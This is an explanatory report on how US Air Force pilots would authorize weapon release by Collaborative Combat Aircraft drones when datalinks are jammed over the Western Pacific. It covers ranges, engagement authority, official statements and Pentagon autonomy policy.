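# Pilot authority over Collaborative Combat Aircraft when their datalinks are jammed in the Western Pacific

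## What Collaborative Combat Aircraft are and where they would fight

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the United States Air Force is buying to fly and fight alongside its crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions. Nobody steers the aircraft by hand. The pilot of a crewed fighter gives it tasks, and onboard software, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, chooses the tactics. The Air Force often calls this pilot the "quarterback".

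The Air Force says that a human will always decide when a CCA fires. In flight, that decision has to travel by datalink, the radio connection that carries orders to the drone and returns its sensor reports and status. An enemy can jam the connection by sending radio energy into a receiver so that it cannot pick out the wanted signal. When a CCA can no longer exchange messages with any human controller, whatever the cause, its condition is called lost link. The Air Force is buying these aircraft mainly for the Indo-Pacific, where the hardest case is a war with China over Taiwan, far from most American bases and against an opponent with strong electronic warfare forces.

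### From design contracts to production orders

Early in 2024 the Air Force paid five companies to design a CCA: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April it kept General Atomics and Anduril for the first batch, which it calls Increment 1. General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper drone, based its aircraft on an experimental type that put endurance ahead of speed and agility. Anduril started from a design called Fury, which it acquired in 2023 when it bought the small firm that developed it. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's, the YFQ-44A, first flew that October.

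The Air Force then placed production orders on 17 June 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, it had invited all five original bidders to compete again and chose the same two. It made the choice four months ahead of schedule, even though a YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off in April, which stopped that type's test flights for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. The aircraft then lost the "Y" that marks a prototype and became the FQ-42 and FQ-44, which the Air Force has since named Vengeance and Fury.

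The Air Force buys the CCA's software and airframes under separate contracts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies may sell mission autonomy for the CCA, three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have money to finish a product quickly, and the service plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. The airframes are already in production, but the Air Force has not yet chosen the software that will control them in combat. Tests continue. Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that an F-22 pilot has directed an FQ-44 from the cockpit, and Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that a YFQ-42 has launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay.

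The planned numbers have grown. In 2023 an Air Force official spoke of a notional 1,000 CCAs, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, wanted more than 100 delivered or on order by 2029. The target became more than 150 by the end of the decade with the contracts of June 2026, and Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, raised it again on 14 September 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) quotes him as intending to have "at least 500" in service by 2032, "performing many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today."

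The figure of 500 aircraft in 2032 is ambitious compared with the money requested so far. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying CCAs in fiscal year 2027. At just under $25 million each, that would buy around 40 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, and fewer once the money also covers spare parts. Going from 150 aircraft around 2030 to 500 in 2032 would require deliveries of well over 100 a year.

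No CCA is in operational service yet. As of early December 2026, the goal was for the first to enter service around the end of the decade, with F-22 pilots as the first airborne controllers and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 to follow (Trevithick, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026). The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one pilot will direct, and past proposals range from three to eight.

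### Missile carriers ahead of the fighters

Of the possible missions, the Air Force has made air superiority the primary one for both Increment 1 designs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*, the aircraft will largely carry missiles for the crewed fighters they accompany, giving each pilot more shots per flight.

Extra missiles are valuable in modern air combat. Fighter pilots now expect to fight beyond visual range, using sensors to find the enemy and radar-guided missiles such as the American AIM-120 to attack. An F-22 carries six of these in its internal bays. After firing them, its pilot has only two short-range missiles and a gun, which are useless against an aircraft fifty miles away, and the nearest reload may be more than a thousand miles behind. A few CCAs carrying additional missiles let the formation keep fighting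 at long range for longer.

A CCA can also fly well ahead of an F-22 and launch missiles from closer in, which gives the target less time to turn and run while the F-22 stays farther from enemy missiles. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, has argued that CCAs would help partly by confusing enemy aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service.

All this puts the drone at risk, and the Air Force accepts that risk because its crewed fleet is small and hard to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) counts 1,098 Air Force fighters in May 2026, below the 1,145 that the law requires. Only 185 are F-22s, which can't be replaced because production ended long ago. The service was also 1,900 pilots short in fiscal 2024. Meanwhile, some analysts expect China to have about 1,000 of its J-20 stealth fighters by 2030.

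A CCA has no pilot aboard. The Air Force says it costs no more than a third as much as an F-35, or less than about $30 million, though the exact figure is secret. Estimates for the F-47 run to $300 million, enough to buy ten or more CCAs. Even so, at 40 aircraft a year, a week of heavy losses could use up a year's production, and a commander with a few dozen CCAs in the whole theatre might guard them more carefully than the phrase "affordable to lose" implies. The Air Force says CCAs will add to its crewed fighters, not replace them.

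### Distances, ranges and bases

The main American air base near Taiwan is Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa. DW's *Japan* puts it 443 nautical miles from Shanghai and even closer to Taiwan's northern tip. Luzon, the main northern island of the Philippines, is also near Taiwan. American forces have an agreement to use several Philippine airfields, but whether Manila would let them fly combat missions from there during a war is unsettled. Guam, a US territory with a large bomber and tanker base, is some 1,700 statute miles from Taiwan. Stillion (2009) puts it about 1,850 statute miles (1,600 nautical miles) from the Taiwan Strait, the water between the island and the mainland.

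An aircraft's combat radius is how far it can fly from its base or last refuelling, carry out its mission and return safely. In May 2025 the Air Force published a chart of combat radii. Military Times' *Air Force eyes longer range for F-47 as combat edge* (2025) gives its figures as 590 nautical miles for the F-22, 670 for the F-35A, more than 700 for the first CCAs and more than 1,000 for the F-47. The table compares two of these radii with map distances to the middle of the Taiwan Strait, all rounded and in nautical miles.

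| Airfield | Distance to mid-strait | F-22 (radius 590) | CCA (radius 700+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lal-lo, northern Luzon | 400 | 190 to spare | 300 to spare |
| Kadena, Okinawa | 460 | 130 to spare | 240 to spare |
| Clark, central Luzon | 560 | 30 to spare | 140 to spare |
| Andersen, Guam | 1,600 | 1,010 short | 900 short |

The official radii may not be accurate. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that most descriptions give the F-22 only about 470 miles and that the higher figure may assume external fuel tanks. It also expects the real radii to exceed the published ones, since the Air Force has good reason to hide them from adversaries. Combat radius also depends on how hard an aircraft must manoeuvre. Early plans gave the CCA a shorter range, but the Air Force lengthened it after officers from its combat command objected that the aircraft could not fly far enough to be useful, especially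 in the Pacific.

Both aircraft can reach the strait unaided from Okinawa or Luzon, but keeping those airfields open would be difficult. In 2009 Stillion counted about 400 Chinese conventional ballistic missiles and 250 cruise missiles able to hit bases in Japan and South Korea, though Misawa, in northern Japan, was still just outside their reach. RAND judges that China can now attack every US base in the Indo-Pacific and that air base defence has not kept pace. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the danger depends directly on a base's distance from China, which makes Kadena the most exposed of the big bases and Guam safer, though still within range.

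Fighters that retreated to Guam would have to refuel on the way to the fight and again on the way home. The last refuelling before the fight has to take place within the fighter's combat radius of the target. For an F-22 fighting over the Taiwan Strait, that is less than 590 nautical miles from the strait. Tankers are airliner-sized, easy to find on radar and unable to outrun a missile, so commanders will want them much farther back. Military Times notes that refuelling may not be possible at all in contested parts of the Pacific.

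Staying out of the fight altogether would concede control of the air to China. *Access Denied?*, a study that FlightGlobal summarizes, finds that both sides would need that control over Taiwan and the surrounding waters, and that the United States would have to seek it largely by attacking Chinese aircraft on patrol there. Those aircraft would be flying close to their own bases.

Under a concept called agile combat employment, the Air Force would respond to the missile threat by moving its units between many small airfields instead of keeping them at a few large ones. CCAs suit this concept because they do not have to be based with the fighters they support. Air Force officers said at a February 2026 symposium that CCAs might take off and land elsewhere and meet the crewed jets in the air (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*).

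The Air Force has named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a CCA unit ready to deploy at short notice. Combat radius is roughly half of an aircraft's total range, so a CCA with a radius of 700 nautical miles could fly around 1,400 nautical miles one way, well short of the distance from California to Hawaii. Unless CCAs can refuel on the way, they will cross the Pacific as cargo, and those that matter in the first days of a war will be the ones already in the region.

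### When the pilot has to leave

A drone and its controlling pilot may run short of fuel at quite different times because they fly from separate airfields and have unequal ranges. Suppose a CCA takes off from northern Luzon, 400 nautical miles from the middle of the strait. The F-22 whose pilot directs it has come from Guam and last refueled 550 nautical miles from that point, which is already close for a tanker. By the official figures, the F-22 has 40 nautical miles of radius to spare, which allows 80 miles of extra flying, or ten minutes at 480 knots. The CCA has 300 to spare, which allows 600 miles, or an hour and a quarter at the same speed. Fuel burned in combat would reduce both times, and the true radii are secret, but modest errors would not eliminate a difference of about an hour.

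A pilot may also leave because the F-22 is damaged or shot down. A commander willing to lose a CCA need not save fuel for its return, so the CCA could stay even longer or fly far beyond the reach of any F-22.

The obvious remedy is for another pilot to take over the drone when the first one turns for home. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are working towards common control systems so that their operators can pass drones to one another. But the second pilot has to be nearby with enough fuel and able to reach the CCA by datalink. If the enemy is jamming the datalink or the next fighter is still an hour away, the CCA may have fuel and missiles left but no human controller.

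With a combat radius of more than 1,000 nautical miles, the F-47 would outlast the drones. TWZ's *F-47 Now Has An Officially Stated Combat Radius Of 1,000+ Nautical Miles* suggests that its pilots could stay on station while several waves of CCAs came and went. Lockheed Martin is also developing low-drag fuel tanks that would extend the F-22's range. But the F-47's first flight is due only before January 2029, and the Air Force plans to pair its first CCAs with the fighters it already has.

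## What it means to authorize a shot in air combat

A CCA that has lost contact with its controller may still have permission to fire that a human gave it earlier. Authorization is a human decision to permit force against a stated target or kind of target, within stated limits. Weapon release is the physical act of firing the missile or dropping the bomb. In a crewed fighter, the same person usually does both within seconds, so pilots seldom need to distinguish them. With a CCA, the pilot authorizes the shot and an aircraft many miles away releases the weapon, possibly minutes later.

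### One engagement beyond visual range

Suppose two F-22s are patrolling east of Taiwan. Well behind them, a controller watches a wider area from an AWACS, a converted airliner with a long-range radar. The air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs the whole air campaign, is above the controller in the chain of command. The pilots fly under rules of engagement, which set out when, against whom and on whose authority they may fire. Weapons control orders specify how sure the pilots must be of a target's identity, and commanders can change these orders for a particular area and time.

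Planners largely determine what the patrol can detect when they decide, before takeoff, where to put the radars. When the AWACS radar picks up an aircraft leaving the Chinese coast, software or an operator links the successive echoes into a track, a digital record of one moving object that friendly crews share by datalink under a common label. From then on, people use the track to make decisions about the aircraft. If two aircraft cross paths and the software swaps their labels, every later decision based on those labels applies to the wrong aircraft.

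The controller and pilots then try to establish whose aircraft it is. Before anyone fires, the rules of engagement require a degree of certainty commonly called positive identification. *JP 3-01*, the Pentagon's manual on countering air and missile threats, uses that term only for identification based on physical evidence: a transponder reply, a radar signature typical of one aircraft type, the airfield the aircraft came from, or a visual sighting, which is impossible at these distances. The manual also describes a weaker method, procedural identification, which relies on behaviour. Crews treat an aircraft as friendly while it keeps to agreed routes, heights and times, and may assume it is hostile if it strays and nothing else identifies it. They may also assign one aircraft's identity to others in its formation, which the manual calls "guilt by association". When many attackers arrive at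 once, a commander may accept these weaker methods, and a higher risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft, so that no attacker gets through.

Somebody must then declare the track hostile. The joint force commander, who leads all American forces in the theatre, approves the criteria and usually gives the air defence commander the power to apply them. The air defence commander can pass that power down to a controller. American crews call an aircraft a "bandit" once they have identified it as an enemy, and a "hostile" if the rules also allow them to fire on it.

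Weapons control orders have three settings. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from the proper authority. Under weapons tight, the normal setting, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft sends no transponder reply and matches no known radar signature, the F-22s must leave it alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. American forces generally announce these settings by voice and text chat rather than by datalink, so someone will have to turn each change into a message that a CCA can act on.

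The controller now commits the F-22s, which means sending them to intercept the track and prepare an attack. Firing requires engagement authority. *JP 3-01* treats the decision to engage as separate from the decision to commit, even when one unit holds both authorities. A joint force commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that a junior officer does not accidentally widen a conflict. This arrangement would be plausible in the first hours of a Taiwan crisis.

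The level of command that holds engagement authority varies. For ground-based defences, *JP 3-01* normally reserves decisions on enemy aircraft for a sector commander or higher, and lets individual units decide for drones and cruise missiles. Where identification is difficult, the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) suggests that a ground radar station called a control and reporting centre may be the lowest level to hold the authority. Fighters usually take directions from a controller, but commanders can authorize them to intercept alone, and may have to if the fight is too far away for close direction. Both documents are older editions, and the Pentagon reissued *JP 3-01* in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The basic scheme survives in the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which still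 lists identification, commit and engagement as the authorities through which a commander runs an air defence battle, along with weapons control orders.

Suppose the flight lead, the senior pilot of the pair, receives engagement authority and the track turns out to be four fighters. She takes the two on the left and assigns her wingman the two on the right. Each pilot checks the range and the radar picture, then fires. The orders have narrowed the choice, but either pilot can still decline to shoot. While the missiles fly, the F-22s follow the targets and send them corrections. The pilots and controller then assess the result, and the flight lead decides whether to fire again, which she may do under the same authorization if the track is still the one she was cleared to attack.

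The right of self-defence applies at every step of the sequence. If the Chinese fighters shoot first, the F-22 pilots may fire back without waiting for a controller, because every set of rules of engagement preserves that right. According to the Air Force's 2025 guidance, the special instructions for the operation determine whether the right extends to defending others, which is what a CCA does when it fires to save its F-22.

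### Command, control and veto

Command and control are broader than authorization. Command is the power to set objectives and give orders. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes command as a continuous job of gathering information, choosing a course of action, issuing orders and checking the results. Control is the flow of information and corrections that keeps the action in line with those orders.

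In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, likens control of CCAs to a flight lead's authority over a wingman. The lead tells the wingman what to do but doesn't fly the wingman's aircraft. Penney describes a scale from directive to descriptive control. Under directive control, the lead orders a specific action, such as an immediate turn away from a missile. Under descriptive control, the lead states the aim and lets the wingman choose the method. A busy lead may "clear off" a wingman to investigate a possible threat alone, within the briefed plan and the rules of engagement.

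Neither style determines who may fire, because a pilot could dictate every turn a CCA makes without ever authorizing a shot, or authorize a shot and let the software choose the approach. Penney also argues that pilots will most want to hand over the details when a fight becomes confusing and they are overloaded, but that is also when software is most likely to misread an unfamiliar situation and need specific orders.

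Oversight means watching closely enough to notice a mistake. A veto is the power to stop an action before it takes effect, so a pilot needs a working datalink and enough time to use the veto. A pilot who learns of a shot only after the missile has launched has oversight but cannot veto the shot.

Authorization and a veto both let a human prevent a shot, but they differ when the human is silent. A CCA that needs authorization holds its fire if no message arrives, while one subject only to a veto signals that it will shoot in, for example, ten seconds and does so unless the pilot objects. The pilot may be silent because she agrees, because she is busy evading a missile, or because jamming has blocked her answer. A veto therefore cannot stop a shot once the link is lost, unless the designers make the CCA treat a lost link as a refusal.

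### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers often describe a person's role in firing a weapon as in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated.

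Ground-based air defence is a rough parallel. Under what *JP 3-01* calls centralized control, a missile battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft. A battery that has lost all communications operates in the autonomous mode, and its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing orders. The parallel is limited because soldiers still run the battery, while a CCA that loses its link has nobody aboard to take over.

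The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can mislead unless the speaker says which function they describe. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines an F-35A commander attacking air defences with MQ-28 Ghost Bats, uncrewed jets that Boeing developed in Australia. The drones recommend a new formation, and the commander lets them choose their own small manoeuvres but keeps authority over lethal force. The commander is therefore on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates this division of labour but does not show that a pilot could sustain it under attack.

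Writers also disagree about when the human has to act. Visser uses "human in the loop" to mean a person who makes the final decision during the mission. CSIS, discussing attacks on supply lines, counts humans as "in the loop" when they encode the rules of engagement for drones that then carry out preplanned missions autonomously. Under that definition, a programmer or planner could count as in the loop after finishing their work days before the shot. An official's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means fairly little unless it is clear what the human decides and when.

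### Three questions to ask of any authorization

An authorization is easier to judge when it is clear what it covers, how long it lasts, and what the human knew when giving it. It can cover one track, a group, a class of aircraft, or everything in an area. It lasts from the decision until the last moment a weapon may still act on it. The human's knowledge includes the evidence of the target's identity, the age of that evidence, and any information about friendly and civilian aircraft nearby. The table describes four cases in these terms.

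| Authorization | Coverage | Duration | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot fires at a track she has identified | One track | About a minute, until the missile arrives | The target's identity and its position seconds ago |
| A pilot orders a CCA to attack two of four fighters flying together | A group, from which the software picks | Until she cancels it or a time limit expires | The group's identity, perhaps inferred from one member |
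| A pilot permits a CCA to attack any J-20 it finds | A class | Until she cancels it or a time limit expires | What a J-20 looks like to the sensors, but not which aircraft the CCA will meet |
| A commander declares weapons free in a zone | An area | Until the commander changes the order | Which friendly flights to expect there |

Under a weapons free order, a pilot in a crewed fighter still decides on every shot. If a CCA acted on that order with no human in contact, the commander's order would be the last human decision before launch.

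The safety of a permission to attack depends on both what it covers and how long it lasts. Permission to attack anything in a small patch of sky may be quite safe if the pilot has just searched that patch and the permission lapses after twenty seconds. Permission to attack a single track can become unsafe with time. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers a little over 8 nautical miles in a minute, so if the CCA loses sight of it for that long, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square nautical miles. After ten minutes, the circle covers about 22,000 square nautical miles. Other aircraft may well have entered it, and unless the CCA can identify its target again, permission to attack "that aircraft" can no longer be tied to one aircraft with any confidence.

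### The AIM-120 after launch

Air forces already accept a weapon that finishes its task without human input. Before launching an AIM-120 missile, the fighter loads it with the target's position and speed. The missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, measuring its own movement, and the fighter can send it corrections by datalink. Near the target, the missile switches on its own radar, finds an aircraft and steers into it.

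For illustration, if a pilot fires from 40 nautical miles at a target approaching at 500 knots, and the missile averages 1,400 knots, the missile reaches the target after about 75 seconds. If the missile's radar takes over 10 nautical miles from the target, the missile guides itself for roughly the last 19 seconds. Real figures vary with altitude, missile version and what the target does.

The human decision arguably ends either when the pilot presses the button, which settles her choice of target, or at the last correction to the missile's aim, almost a minute later in this example. The missile's radar then briefly searches a small region, and if the pilot has done her job, the aircraft she chose is the only one there. Her authorization covers one track, lasts little more than a minute and uses fresh information. The search is part of carrying out her decision, even though a machine does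 it. Pentagon policy accordingly classes such a missile as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

That reasoning depends on how the pilot uses the missile. The missile's radar does not check that the aircraft it has found is the one she identified. If the target turned sharply and the corrections stopped, the missile may search the wrong place and home on another aircraft. Pilots can also fire the same AIM-120 with its radar on from the start and no track loaded, a launch they call "maddog". The pilot then chooses only a direction, and the missile may attack whatever it finds ahead.

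The pilot also cannot reliably cancel a shot after launch. *JP 3-01* defines two orders for stopping an attack by ground-based batteries. "Cease engagement" halts further firing but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires crews to stop missiles in flight if technically possible. An F-22 pilot who notices a mistake after launch can stop sending corrections, but this only makes the shot less accurate. The missile will still fly on, turn on its radar, and search for the target using an older estimate of its position.

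An AIM-120 and a CCA can both act on a human's choice after contact has ended, but accepting the missile does not necessarily mean accepting the CCA. The missile flies independently for only seconds, in one small region, and cannot wait or turn back to look for another target. A CCA could stay for more than an hour after its F-22 has left, covering hundreds of miles, with several missiles and a choice of targets.

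Suppose instead that the pilot gives the CCA one track, and the CCA keeps it in view and fires thirty seconds later. It is then fair to compare the CCA to a missile. The pilot's decision ends about 105 seconds before impact instead of 75, and no person checks the target again before release, but her authorization still covers only one aircraft and the information behind it is only slightly older. The more narrowly the pilot limits a CCA, the more it resembles a missile.

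### Control from the cockpit or from a command centre

An officer in the air operations centre or aboard an AWACS could direct a CCA instead of a pilot. CSIS's study, by a think-tank researcher and three serving colonels, uses three fictional air campaigns against an equally strong enemy to examine which arrangement suits which mission. It finds a trade-off between tactical responsiveness, the ability to react to sudden changes in a fight, and operational effectiveness, the ability to concentrate aircraft where the whole campaign needs them.

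For offensive missions against enemy fighters and air defences, CSIS favours having pilots control CCAs from the cockpit. It gives the example of two F-35s, each with four CCAs, that meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader can order the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back and reassess. To do this, she needs ready-made tasks that she can assign quickly, because managing every detail would soon overload her with information.

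For defence against a large air and missile attack, CSIS instead favours controlling the CCAs from an AWACS or a ground centre, because a commander has to coordinate ground batteries, warships and aircraft over a wide area. It also prefers a command centre for interdiction, the planned attack of supply lines and reinforcements, except when crews are searching an area for mobile targets and need to react to what they find. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, the controller on the ground becomes "a kind of cockpit".

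Central control can disadvantage the pilots who lose their drones. CSIS describes a scenario in which F-35s are sweeping for enemy fighters with CCAs when a command post learns that the enemy is about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post can send the CCAs to protect it, while the F-35s continue their sweep at greater risk. A pilot who was counting on the CCAs' missiles may disagree with the decision, but she cannot see the wider battle.

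The Air Force's 2019 counterair doctrine gives some historical support to CSIS's preference for the cockpit. The service considers it seldom, if ever, appropriate to control counterair missions directly from outside the cockpit, especially offensive ones. It cites Afghanistan, where the analyst Benjamin Lambeth found that fast communications let distant headquarters interfere in tactical decisions. Target approval slowed, and some moving targets escaped. Commanders can keep firm limits on force without running each mission. During the patrols over southern Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, they heavily restricted attacks on Iraqi air defences but let crews decide how to fly.

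The CSIS study does not test its conclusions but recommends war games, exercises and simulations to do so. Its scenarios assume that both sides can still support their forces with space and cyber capabilities. A war over Taiwan would also mix mission types. The same CCAs might attack Chinese patrols in the morning and defend Okinawa against missiles in the afternoon, with control passing from pilots to an air defence commander and back. *JP 3-01* requires both parties to a temporary transfer of engagement authority, and their subordinates, to acknowledge it. Jamming could interrupt any of those messages.

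CSIS focuses mainly on who assigns tasks to the drones and leaves open who may permit them to fire. A pilot can pass on only the authority she holds. If the commander has delegated engagement authority to her, she can authorize a CCA's shot over a single datalink. If the commander has kept it, each shot outside self-defence needs one permission from the commander to the pilot and another from the pilot to the CCA, so an enemy can stop the shot by blocking either message.

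## What the Air Force has promised and what Pentagon rules require

An enemy can jam the pilot's messages, which gives the Air Force a reason to want a CCA that can fire without them. Since at least 2022, its officials have publicly discussed who will decide when a CCA fires, and their wording has varied. Their statements are not binding, but a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons is. The directive's latest public version dates from January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

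### Statements from 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, Major General Scott Jobe briefed reporters on the future drones. He was then director of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* quotes him: "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." He saw no path "right now" to a drone that would be effective in war and also respect American values and the law of armed conflict. The article adds, in the reporter's words, that a human would make the final decision "for the foreseeable future". Jobe's "right now" similarly leaves room for change, because he was objecting to the technology of the day.

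In 2023 Jobe said that the Air Force planned to keep a human in or on the loop, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for 'tethered' and 'untethered' CCA drone operations*. He said the service expected jamming to prevent this at times, and had provided for those times through mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy, so that the drones could "still be effective in the fight". He did not explain what "effective" meant. A CCA with no human contact could be useful by jamming enemy radars or drawing enemy missiles, but his mention of rules of engagement suggests that planners had at least considered whether it may fire.

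At the same event Brigadier General Dale White, who ran the programme, said that flexibility in how closely the drones stay with crewed aircraft "can't be limited by the design of the materiel solution" and had to come from mission planning. If the Air Force applied the same principle to weapons, it would buy a CCA able to fire in many circumstances and leave planners to set the limits before each flight.

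In May 2024, after riding in an F-16 flown by software, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall told the Associated Press that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, which is a weaker commitment than requiring a human to authorize it.

The Air Force's next statement came in February 2026, with the first flights carrying inert weapons. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, it promised that a human would keep authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing". For later operations, it said only that the CCA would work within the command structures and legal frameworks that govern all Air Force weapons. As the directive shows, those frameworks leave room for autonomous weapons.

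In July, when a prototype FQ-44 fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert, the Air Force made the promise in its strongest form, without a time limit. Its release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", that the decision to release any weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator", and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Yet the same release quotes White, by then a full general overseeing the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, as saying that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

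### Making the two July sentences agree

The easiest way to reconcile them is to separate the decision from its execution. The pilot picks a track and consents to the shot. The software then flies the CCA into range, passes the target's position to the missile and chooses the moment of launch. On this reading, the "sequence" covers only steps that follow the pilot's decision, and her parameters are narrow, such as a specific track, within the next two minutes and west of a given line. The release also calls CCAs "semi-autonomous", which is consistent with this reading because the Pentagon's definition of that word lets software time the shot.

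But the pilot could also make her decision by setting the parameters. She marks out an area, names a type of enemy aircraft and sets a time limit, and the software fires at whatever meets the description. A human has permitted the release, and the drone has run the whole sequence within her limits. White's words fit this reading at least as well, but the flat statement that a CCA will not employ weapons autonomously fits only if "autonomously" means "without any human permission".

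White was describing what the aircraft can do, and the unsigned statement beside his describes what the Air Force will allow. Both can be true, but then the human's exclusive role depends on a choice the service is free to change.

Suppose a pilot sets her parameters, the enemy cuts the link, and a fighter she has never seen flies into the area. The CCA holds its fire if she had to decide on that particular track, but shoots if setting the parameters counts as her decision. The phrase "at all times" would remove the problem if it were literally true, but the Air Force cannot guarantee a radio link. Perhaps it meant that a CCA with no controller may not fire. That would settle the matter, but the press release doesn't include such a rule.

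Anduril, which makes the FQ-44, has described a similar gap between ability and permission in its Altius drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, these drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, and Anduril marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call to engage or abort. This is only a hint about how the CCA will work. The article also warns that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a maker's label is weak evidence of how a drone will behave.

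### How the Pentagon would classify a CCA

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to "a number of news reports", the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it an operator "has always been in the loop". It requires the services to design weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon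 and the situation. The judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as the AIM-120, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the missile, but the operator must choose the targets. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

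It is stricter about groups. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or "a particular model of tank or aircraft". A CCA with permission to attack any J-20 it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon under Pentagon policy, however small the area or short the time. The table applies the definitions to some plausible orders.

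| What the CCA does | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at one track that the pilot selected, at a moment the software chooses | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at the same track after the link fails, having kept it in view | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Divides its missiles among four fighters that the pilot selected as a flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at any J-20 in an area that the pilot set | Autonomous | Yes |
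| Shoots down a missile heading for the F-22 while the pilot can still stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption for defence |
| Does the same when the Air Force plans for it to have no link | Autonomous | Yes, on the better reading |

Even the table's clear cases can become doubtful in flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may attack them one by one. Fighters scatter much faster. If a pilot assigns a CCA a flight of four and the four split up, the CCA is arguably still engaging her group only as long as it can tell those aircraft from others. The directive does not specify how closely a group must stay together.

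The definition also depends on intended use, so the same aircraft with the same software may be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on the next. Just Security notes that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of the policy governing their use.

### What the drone must do when it cannot meet its limits

A weapon of any category must complete engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator (paragraph 1.2.a). If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, and jamming cuts off that input.

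Suppose a pilot selects a flight of four fighters as targets and limits the CCA's attack to one area and ten minutes. The link fails after four minutes, and two minutes later a pair of the fighters leaves the area. The pilot can't authorize the CCA to follow, so it has to leave the pair alone. It may still attack the other two, but only until the ten minutes are up. The rule can only govern the time before launch, because an AIM-120 can't be recalled in flight.

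The directive sets no maximum for time or area, so the strength of the protection depends on the limits that people set. If the pilot had allowed an hour and a stretch of sea 200 miles wide, the CCA could keep operating for an hour after its last contact without breaking the rule.

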